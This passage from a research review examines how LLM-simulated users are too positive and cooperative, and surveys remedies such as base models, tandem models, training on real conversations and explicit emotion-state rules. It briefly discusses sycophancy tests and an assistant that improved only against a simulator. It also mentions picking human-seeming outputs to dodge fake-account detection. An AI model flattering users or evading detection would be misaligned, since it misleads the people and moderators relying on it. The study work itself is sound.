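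When simulating users, Luna mostly reacted to whether the assistant was correct. When the assistant endorsed a belief that a model judge considered wrong, Luna disputed the endorsement 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for people. In one conversation about black holes, the real user repeated their mistaken argument, while Luna, playing that user, refuted it. Tests of sycophancy check whether an assistant gives in when a user insists. If the simulated user insists mainly when the assistant is wrong, giving in is often the right response.

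The size of Luna's error depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of its messages said that the assistant had misread the request. A check of 40 of these messages suggested that about half were insistence, worded differently. Counting that half as pushback cuts the shortfall in pushback from 12 points to about 5, and counting all such messages removes it.

### Emotion and cooperation come apart

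These studies show that simulated people can distort results by volunteering information, staying interested or checking facts, but none shows that excess positivity caused the distortion. Unrealistic cooperation and unrealistic emotion often occur together in a chat model, but a newer model can improve on one and not the other.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, measured emotion and feedback separately. They gave simulated users the same tasks that people had brought to a chatbot in about 1,000 real conversations, from travel planning to mental health. Each model played either a generic user or one with a persona written for the task. A classifier labelled the emotion in each sentence, and a language model labelled the feedback in each message, such as praise or a request to try again. The gap between simulated and real users is the percentage of the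 simulated users' labels that would have to change to match the proportions in the human conversations.

| Simulator | Emotion gap, generic | Emotion gap, persona | Feedback gap, generic | Feedback gap, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18.8 | 18.7 | 45.4 | 45.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 11.9 | 10.3 | 27.6 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 27.5 | 27.3 |

With a persona, GPT-5.2 nearly matched people's emotions, but its feedback still differed greatly from theirs. Simulated users generally praised the chatbot much more than people did, so a test that counted praise as a sign of success would be too favourable, even if the simulator's emotional expression seemed realistic. GPT-5.2's persona users also wrote an average of 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 150 for people, so a close match on emotion is little evidence that the rest of their behaviour is realistic.

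The small emotion gap may not hold in more upsetting situations. People mostly ask a chatbot for help with things like a CV or a song and express little emotion, and the classifier counted uncertain cases as neutral. A model can match these mostly neutral messages more easily than messages from someone whose flight has just been cancelled.

### Training a system on simulated people

When developers train an assistant on simulated users, the assistant adapts to whatever those users reward. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small model against different simulators. One copy trained with a model that was only prompted to act as a user. In conversations with that simulator, the copy's score from model judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100.

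Suh and colleagues then had 283 people work on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and choose the better response at each turn. People preferred the trained copy to the untrained original 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, so its 20-point improvement in simulation brought them no measurable benefit. A copy that had practised with a simulator trained on real users' messages won 58.1% of the time. The experiment varied the simulator's realism in general, so it does not show how much of the failure came from unrealistic emotion.

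### Crowds, panic and contagion

The bias could do more harm in simulations of crowds, because a small error can determine whether an emotion spreads at all. Suppose each alarmed person alarms 1.2 others on average, while each alarmed agent alarms only 0.8. In a large crowd that mixes freely, the real alarm can spread to nearly a third of the people. The simulated alarm dies out after affecting an average of five agents, including the first (1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5). A planner who relied on the simulation might approve an exit too narrow for a panicking crowd.

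This argument is about what could happen, and the evidence on simulated crowds does not settle the direction of the error. Durupinar's agents did panic, and some stayed alarmed after reaching safety, but there was no human crowd to compare them with. Simulated chatrooms seem to have too little conflict, with agents who rarely disagree. A researcher studying how outrage spreads would also find little of it in Qiang's network, where most replies to a neutral post were positive.

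Emotional contagion between real people can be so weak that a modest bias would hide it. The Facebook experiment found effects of at most about 0.02 standard deviations. If the bias in a simulated version were 0.1 standard deviations larger in one condition than the other, the error would be about five times the largest effect found.

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) advises caution in simulating polarisation, misinformation and emotional contagion, because readers found the users in simulated Reddit discussions too polite and too ready to agree. The researchers did not test whether this changed the outcome of a simulated policy or intervention.

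### Trainee clinicians

Trainee clinicians may learn from reactions that real patients don't have. Hoang and colleagues' simulated patients with depression stopped sounding stuck much sooner than human patients did, so a trainee would get less practice with someone who is stuck.

Trainees may also draw the wrong lesson from a simulated patient who becomes hopeful whatever they do. If they have just offered reassurance, they will think it worked. In much the same way, the sales agent in Chen's study would learn to pitch. The opposite error is possible in general medicine, where simulated patients with respiratory complaints expressed more disgust, sadness and fear than actors did. A trainee used to these simulated patients might miss the distress of a patient who sounds calm.

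These studies compared conversations and did not follow trainees into clinics, so it is unknown how much this harms real patients. The risk also depends on the skill being practised. A simulated patient who is too cheerful can still help a student practise asking about allergies, but is a poor partner for practising how to give bad news.

### Uses that survive the bias

A simulation can still be useful when the result does not depend on how people react. A service agent that refunds the wrong order has made a real mistake, even if the simulated customer is patient and polite. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. Simulated customers may therefore be a good way to find an agent's own mistakes. But the user alone was responsible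 for 62.2% of the failures with people, so simulated customers are a poor way to test how an agent copes with confused customers.

Simulators can also narrow down a long list of designs. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. In the angry-customer example, 120 human conversations would be enough to check two systems this way.

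Simulated discussions can also serve as reading material, for instance to fill a prototype forum. Bouleimen and colleagues showed 203 people real Reddit threads next to versions written by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, and asked which was human. The participants chose the simulated thread 39% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the human thread, they recognised it in about 22% of cases. They mistook Llama's threads for human 44% of the time, and GPT-4o's 34% of the time.

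The researchers made the task easier for the models by copying the length of each comment and the order of replies from the real thread. The topics were also mostly mild, such as food and sports. Even when simulated threads pass as human, that doesn't show that their emotions are realistic. Among the participants who were best at spotting the simulated threads, nearly half mentioned their formal or unnatural style, but only 1.8% mentioned that they were too positive.

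## Ways to make simulated emotion more lifelike

Developers have tried to make simulated people more realistic by changing the prompt, choosing or training a different model, and keeping a running record of the character's emotions. These methods often make the text seem more human, but no test so far has shown that any of them reproduces how people's valence changes over a whole conversation. This is mainly because most tests ask judges for ratings instead of comparing the simulation with real conversations.

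### Personas, examples and instructions

The simplest remedy is a better prompt. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum, imitating a particular user each time. They then trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from human ones. If the imitation were perfect, the classifier would be right 50% of the time.

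A persona description, which ChatGPT wrote from the user's earlier replies, hardly made the model's replies harder to detect and sometimes made them slightly easier to detect. The classifier was still right at least 85% of the time. Adding ten of the user's own replies to the prompt lowered its accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant material from the user's earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Ten real replies show what a particular person's sarcasm looks like, which a description like "sarcastic and interested in politics" does not.

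Further training on users' replies made several chat models harder to detect but some base models easier to detect. Base models were generally the hardest to detect, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion. The best combinations of prompt and training lowered detection accuracy to between 75% and 85%. Generating 20 drafts and keeping the one that a second classifier scored as most human usually lowered it by another 5 to 10 percentage points.

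Emotional tone remained one of the clearest signs of a model after these improvements. A score for toxic language was still among the most useful clues, and it ranked higher than before on X and Reddit. The higher rank does not mean the emotional gap grew, because other clues, such as hashtags and emojis, had become less useful. Models' use of positive emotion words still differed from people's on X and Bluesky, and their use of negative ones still differed on Reddit. The analysis measures how well each feature separates models from people, not which group scores higher, so it cannot show whether the remaining gap is a positivity bias.

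Replies that sounded more human were also further in meaning from what the user actually wrote. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. A simulated customer could therefore sound human but be angry about the wrong thing. Pagan and colleagues describe sounding human and matching the user's meaning as competing goals. However, the two seem closer to unrelated in their data on the 20 drafts, where the most human-sounding draft was also the closest in meaning 5 to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

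A prompt can also specify the emotion. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated customer one of 22 emotions, such as exasperation or dread, along with a level of politeness, urgency and trust. The customer keeps that emotion throughout the conversation but can express it differently as things go well or badly, and can leave if dissatisfied. This helps test whether a service agent can cope with unhappy customers. It does not show what share of simulated customers should be unhappy to be realistic, because a model made up the emotions based on the tasks.

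The same kind of instruction can also have very different effects in different models. An agent running on GLM-5.3 completed 66.5% of the tasks in all three attempts when GLM-5.2 played the customers, but only 31.7% when Qwen3-235B played them. Singh and colleagues had no human customers for comparison, so it is unclear which simulator was more realistic. Instructions about manner are no more dependable. Telling simulated shoppers to be less polite made the agent's success rates more realistic for some groups of people and less realistic for others.

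### Starting from a base model

If post-training causes part of the bias, a simulation could use the base model instead of the chat version. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, tested this with seven open base models and their chat versions. Each model wrote a person's next message in real conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads, chats with AI assistants and travel planning. The researchers compared these messages with the human ones using MAUVE, a score that reaches 1 when two sets of texts are statistically indistinguishable. On Reddit and the two collections of AI chats, the reported base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and the chat versions scored much lower.

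In one travel conversation, the user had a private list of preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When the travel assistant opened by asking how they were, the real user and the base model both replied that they were fine, while the chat model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across the models, chat versions expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. Part of this gap comes from the counting, because chat models copied the list's wording, which made their preferences easier to spot. The result is clearer evidence that base models reduce over-engagement than that they reduce positivity bias.

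Kang and colleagues did not measure valence. Their MAUVE scores rely on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and they warn that such embeddings typically ignore a speaker's emotional state. A model could therefore score 0.97 and still get the emotions wrong.

Base models also gave more varied replies to the same conversation. A simulation needs this variety, because a few facts about someone's age and job fit many different people. But each simulated person must also stay consistent from one message to the next, and a base model's replies can vary simply because it has lost track of who is speaking. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models sometimes go off topic and stop reflecting a person's intentions in long conversations.

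One approach uses a "tandem" of two models. A base model writes several candidate messages, and a chat model picks one without editing it. In conversations about booking hotels and restaurants, the tandem matched the order in which people asked questions and gave information more closely than either kind of model did alone. Its output was also nearly as varied as that of the base models.

The chat model could still bring back some positivity through the drafts it picks. Suppose 30% of the drafts are angry, and the chat model is half as likely to pick an angry draft as any other. The share of angry messages then falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. A developer can check for this by comparing the valence of chosen and rejected drafts.

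Base versions of the newest models may not be available. If a chat model's weights are public, steering its internal activity towards the user role could be a substitute, but Jeong and colleagues found that strong steering exaggerated simulated students' doubts and mistakes.

### Training on real conversations

A developer with enough human conversations can train a simulator on them. *TRACER* presents a simulator trained on 8,040 sessions between customers and merchants' service agents on a mobile app. In the first stage, the model learned to write each customer's next message. In the second, it held whole conversations with a service agent and earned rewards for matching the real customer's final level of interest and for getting there by a similar course.

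| Customers | Left contact details | Outcome matched the real customer's |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 51.2% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 5.8% | 50.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, prompted | 79.7% | 58.4% |
| TRACER, first stage only | 12.2% | 57.6% |
| TRACER, both stages | 50.3% | 79.0% |

The first stage alone made customers far too reluctant, even though it trained the model on real messages. Small errors in single messages can add up over a conversation. If customers can leave at ten points and have a 7% chance of leaving at each, about half stay to the end. If the chance is 19%, only 12% do. Such an error is hard to see in any one message, but training on whole conversations can correct it.

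The fully trained simulator also better reproduced differences between customers. Within groups of similar customers, the rate at which its simulated customers left contact details differed from the real rate by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 39 or more for other developers' simulators. Each group had only about five real sessions, so some of that error is chance. Annotators who saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side picked out the real one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. They did so more than 98% of the time when the simulated conversation came from any of several general-purpose chat models.

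This is the strongest comparison with human trajectories among these remedies, but the trajectories track interest in the merchant's offer, not emotion. The reward would also need to change before it could be used for valence, because it relies on dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences to line them up before comparing them. Suppose a real customer's interest goes 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and a simulated one's goes 1, 2, 3, 3, 3. The method lines them up perfectly and measures no error, although the simulated customer reached 3 two turns too early. This tolerance improved the results for interest in an offer, but it could hide positive drift in valence, where cheering up too soon is the error a developer wants to remove.

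Depression is harder to simulate this way because recordings of real patients are scarce. For *Eeyore*, Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) trained a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,042 conversations collected from Reddit forums, counselling videos and chats between crowd workers. Each conversation came with a profile rating the person's symptoms from absent to severe. Moderate and severe cases were too common at first, so the researchers rebalanced the collection to keep the model from portraying everyone as severely depressed.

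They then applied preference training, the same technique that may make chat models too positive, but with realism as the goal. To create pairs of better and worse replies, they altered 30% of a patient's profile, for example by changing a severe symptom to a mild one, and treated the reply based on the altered profile as the worse one. In a final round, they used 250 choices by mental health professionals, who had picked the reply that sounded more like a real depressed person with that profile.

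Fifteen counsellors and advanced psychology students talked to Eeyore and to two prompted simulators based on GPT-4o. They rated Eeyore higher on every quality, including whether it expressed depression without being "overly dramatic nor emotionally flat", which directly addresses overshoot. With so few raters, some of the differences were not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues did not check whether Eeyore's emotions change over time as human patients' do, so its simulated patients may still improve too soon. It is also unclear how varied those patients are. Of the roughly 1,500 training conversations in which the person's age was known, only 14 came from someone aged 65 or over, so the model had few examples of depression in old age.

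### Keeping a record of the character's emotion

A chat model has no separate record of its character's mood. It infers the mood from the conversation each time it writes, so one kind message can undo the anger built up over ten turns. A program outside the model can keep this record, update it after each message and put the current values into the next prompt.

Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gives a simple rule for this:

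new change = *μ* × previous change + (1 − *μ*) × (signal − valence)

new valence = valence + new change

The signal is the VADER score of the latest exchange, and *μ* sets how strongly the previous change carries on. Subaharan calls *μ* inertia, but it makes a rise or fall in mood persist, not the mood itself. In the invented example below, a customer whose valence starts at zero receives an insult and then three kind messages. The last three columns show the customer's valence after each message.

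| Message | Signal | Low inertia (*μ* = 0) | Moderate (*μ* = 0.8) | Excessive (*μ* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | −0.8 | −0.80 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Apology | +0.4 | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| Refund offer | +0.4 | +0.40 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Confirmation | +0.4 | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.02 |

With *μ* at 0, the customer is furious and then perfectly happy one message later. At 0.8, the apology does not help at first, and the customer's valence turns positive only after the third kind message. At 0.95, the customer is still slightly negative at the end, but the insult barely upset them, because a high *μ* slows anger as well as forgiveness. It takes many hostile messages to make this customer angry.

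The rule can also create positive drift. If the kind messages continue, the customer with moderate inertia reaches a valence of 0.67 after the seventh, well above the 0.4 of the messages themselves, because the upward movement continues past its target. Subaharan observed a similar overshoot. A rule with different speeds for rising and falling would avoid both problems. For example, valence could move 80% of the way towards a signal below it but only 20% of the way towards one above it. The same four messages then give −0.64, −0.43, −0.27 and −0.13. Those percentages can only be validated against human conversations.

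Subaharan tested the original rule in a scripted 25-turn philosophical discussion that turned hostile at turn 6 and friendly at turn 14. With *μ* at 0 or 0.8, valence became positive at about turn 14 in all five runs, and with *μ* at 0.95 it never recovered. These figures describe the stored valence, so they mainly confirm how the equation behaves. They do not show that the model's text was more lifelike, and the test had no human participants for comparison. The signal also includes the model's own replies, so a model with a positivity bias keeps pushing the stored valence upwards.

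A record can also fade with time. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sentipolis*, simulated 12 hours in a small town of 25 agents and stored each agent's valence, arousal and sense of control. A departure from neutral halves every 120 minutes:

state after *t* minutes = state × 2^(−*t*/120)

After 2.6 hours, the agents keep 41% of a mood. The adults in the Bronx study kept 28% of a negative mood and 35.5% of a positive one. By that standard, the agents' bad moods last somewhat too long, which would lower their valence after an argument. People have their own baselines, but all the agents return to the same neutral point at the same speed, so differences between them have to come from their personalities and experiences.

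Fu and colleagues had three language models judge the conversations. When the agents ran on GPT-5.2, emotional continuity scores at least doubled and believability scores rose by 35 to 85%. When the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, continuity also improved, but believability fell by 7 to 26%. The researchers suspect that the smaller model treated its emotion as an instruction to exaggerate. Continuity is also a poor test for positivity bias, since an agent that is cheerful all day is consistent.

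*PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) tracks how much a simulated therapy client trusts the therapist. The client shares each memory in their profile only once trust reaches the level set for it, so they might discuss poor sleep early but hold back a childhood rejection. After each message from the therapist, the model chooses the client's emotional reaction, then a behaviour. If the behaviour is resistance, the model also chooses a form, such as giving short answers, changing the subject or becoming defensive.

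Raters with a background in psychology compared PatientAct's clients with those from three other simulators, all using GPT-4o. They gave PatientAct 4.15 out of 5 for emotional authenticity, against 3.83 for the next best, and 3.82 against 3.15 for the quality of its resistance. A GPT-5.4 judge often disagreed with them. When the researchers removed the steps for reaction, behaviour and resistance, the human rating for emotional authenticity fell from 4.15 to 3.65, while the judge's rose from 4.17 to 4.35. A developer who relied on the judge would have removed steps that people found valuable. The judges in *Sentipolis* agreed much better with human annotators, so developers need to check the judge against human ratings for each simulation.

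The trust rule draws on a study of 212 real counselling sessions, which found that trust rose often by small amounts and fell less often by larger ones. But Sabour and colleagues did not compare their simulated clients' trust or valence with those sessions turn by turn. Trust starts at 2.5 and can rise by up to 0.5 per turn, so a client could reach the maximum of 4 after three very good messages. That would be as rushed as the change in the simulated depressed patients who stopped sounding stuck by about the third turn.

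*EIBench* (2026) tries to prevent sudden jumps in emotion. Its prompt gives the simulated user scores for anger and trust, normally lets each change by at most 8 points per turn, and tells the model not to accept apologies too quickly. A large improvement normally requires several good turns. These limits can slow a recovery, but developers still need human conversations to judge how slow it should be.

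### When a remedy goes too far

A simulation can also become too negative, and some tests reward this. *EmoPatient* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulated patients who had just received a terminal prognosis. A second model, the "Emotion Director", read the conversation after each turn and set how intense and controlled the patient's next reaction should be. GPT-5 mini then scored the conversations from 1 to 5 for shock, fear, emotional breakdown and mixed feelings.

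Wu and colleagues interpret higher scores as greater realism, but the scale measures how strongly each emotion appears. A patient who weeps through every turn gets the top score for breakdown, and one who quietly asks about the next step gets the lowest, although both kinds of patient exist. A score of 5 means that breakdown dominates the patient's tone. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average breakdown score was 2.68 for the plain simulator, 4.05 with a fixed instruction about emotion and 4.71 with the Emotion Director. These scores show that the Director makes patients more distressed, but they don't establish that it makes them more realistic. The researchers name validation by clinicians as a next step.

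The Director may also make patients more alike. Wu and colleagues gave each patient a neutral, distrustful or talkative personality. Average shock scores for the three personalities differed by up to 0.57 points with the plain simulator but by at most 0.25 with the Director, and the gaps for the other three emotions narrowed too. These differences between averages are small, and scores near the top of a scale have less room to vary, but pushing every patient towards distress does not restore the variety of real patients.

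Overshoot is a particular risk in medical simulations because simulated patients may already be too negative, as they were when Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues compared them with actors. A developer who adds distress before measuring the bias could make it worse.

Correcting the average is not enough either. Suppose 30% of real customers are furious, with a valence of −0.9, and the other 70% are mildly annoyed, at −0.1. The average is −0.34. Instructing the model to be more negative could give every simulated customer a valence of −0.34. The measured bias would then be zero, but none of the customers would be furious, so a company could not use them to test how its service agent handles fury. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* compared how much actions vary within and between people, and the same comparison for valence would reveal this problem.

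### The risks of realistic hostility

One objection to undoing part of a chat model's training for the sake of realism is that this training is meant to stop the model from abusing people or encouraging despair. Kang and colleagues answer that a simulator's output usually goes to a researcher or another AI system, not to the public. They add that researchers need hostile posts to test ways of moderating a forum. If people read the output, the usual rules for human content can apply, or the chat model in the tandem can filter out harmful drafts.

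This answer works well when a simulated customer shouts at a service agent in a closed test, but less well when trainees have to read what a simulated patient writes. Eeyore's profiles include the severity of suicidal thoughts, and its developers warned testers that the conversations might be upsetting. Filtering out the angriest drafts also makes the simulation more positive again, so developers should measure valence after filtering as well as before.

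Impersonation is a more serious risk than rudeness. Pagan and colleagues selected the replies that a classifier was most likely to mistake for human ones, and someone running fake accounts could do the same to avoid detection. Sabour and colleagues warn that a realistic simulated client could help someone build a therapy chatbot that works without supervision. These risks are a reason to restrict access to realistic simulators and keep them separate from public assistants. They are a weaker reason to make simulated customers cheerful, because ordinary chat models can already write angry text on request.

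### An order of checks for building a simulation

Someone building a simulation can avoid much wasted work by measuring the bias before trying to fix it. The following order puts the cheap checks first:

1. Decide whether the result depends on emotion at all.
2. Collect human conversations from the same setting, and set some people's conversations aside for testing only. If conversations differ with a standard deviation of 0.4 in valence, about 65 human and 1,000 simulated ones give the gap at a particular turn to within 0.1.
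3. Try several models with a plain prompt, including a base model and a reasoning model if possible. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, for example, OpenAI's o3 came closest to people's valence.
4. Label some simulated and some human messages by hand, to find out whether the scoring tool makes different errors on each.
5. Compare valence turn by turn, then the transition matrices, because an overall average can hide drift.
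6. Compare the spread between people, and count the very negative messages separately. This shows whether the simulation includes the furious few and whether it has too many of them.
7. Change what the other speaker does, for instance by adding an insult or an apology, and check that simulated people react about as strongly and for about as long as real ones.
8. Add one remedy at a time and repeat the comparisons on the conversations set aside. Real examples in the prompt are the easiest to try, followed by a base model or tandem, a record of emotion and finally training, which needs the most data.
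9. Before acting on the result, repeat the most important comparison with a small number of people.
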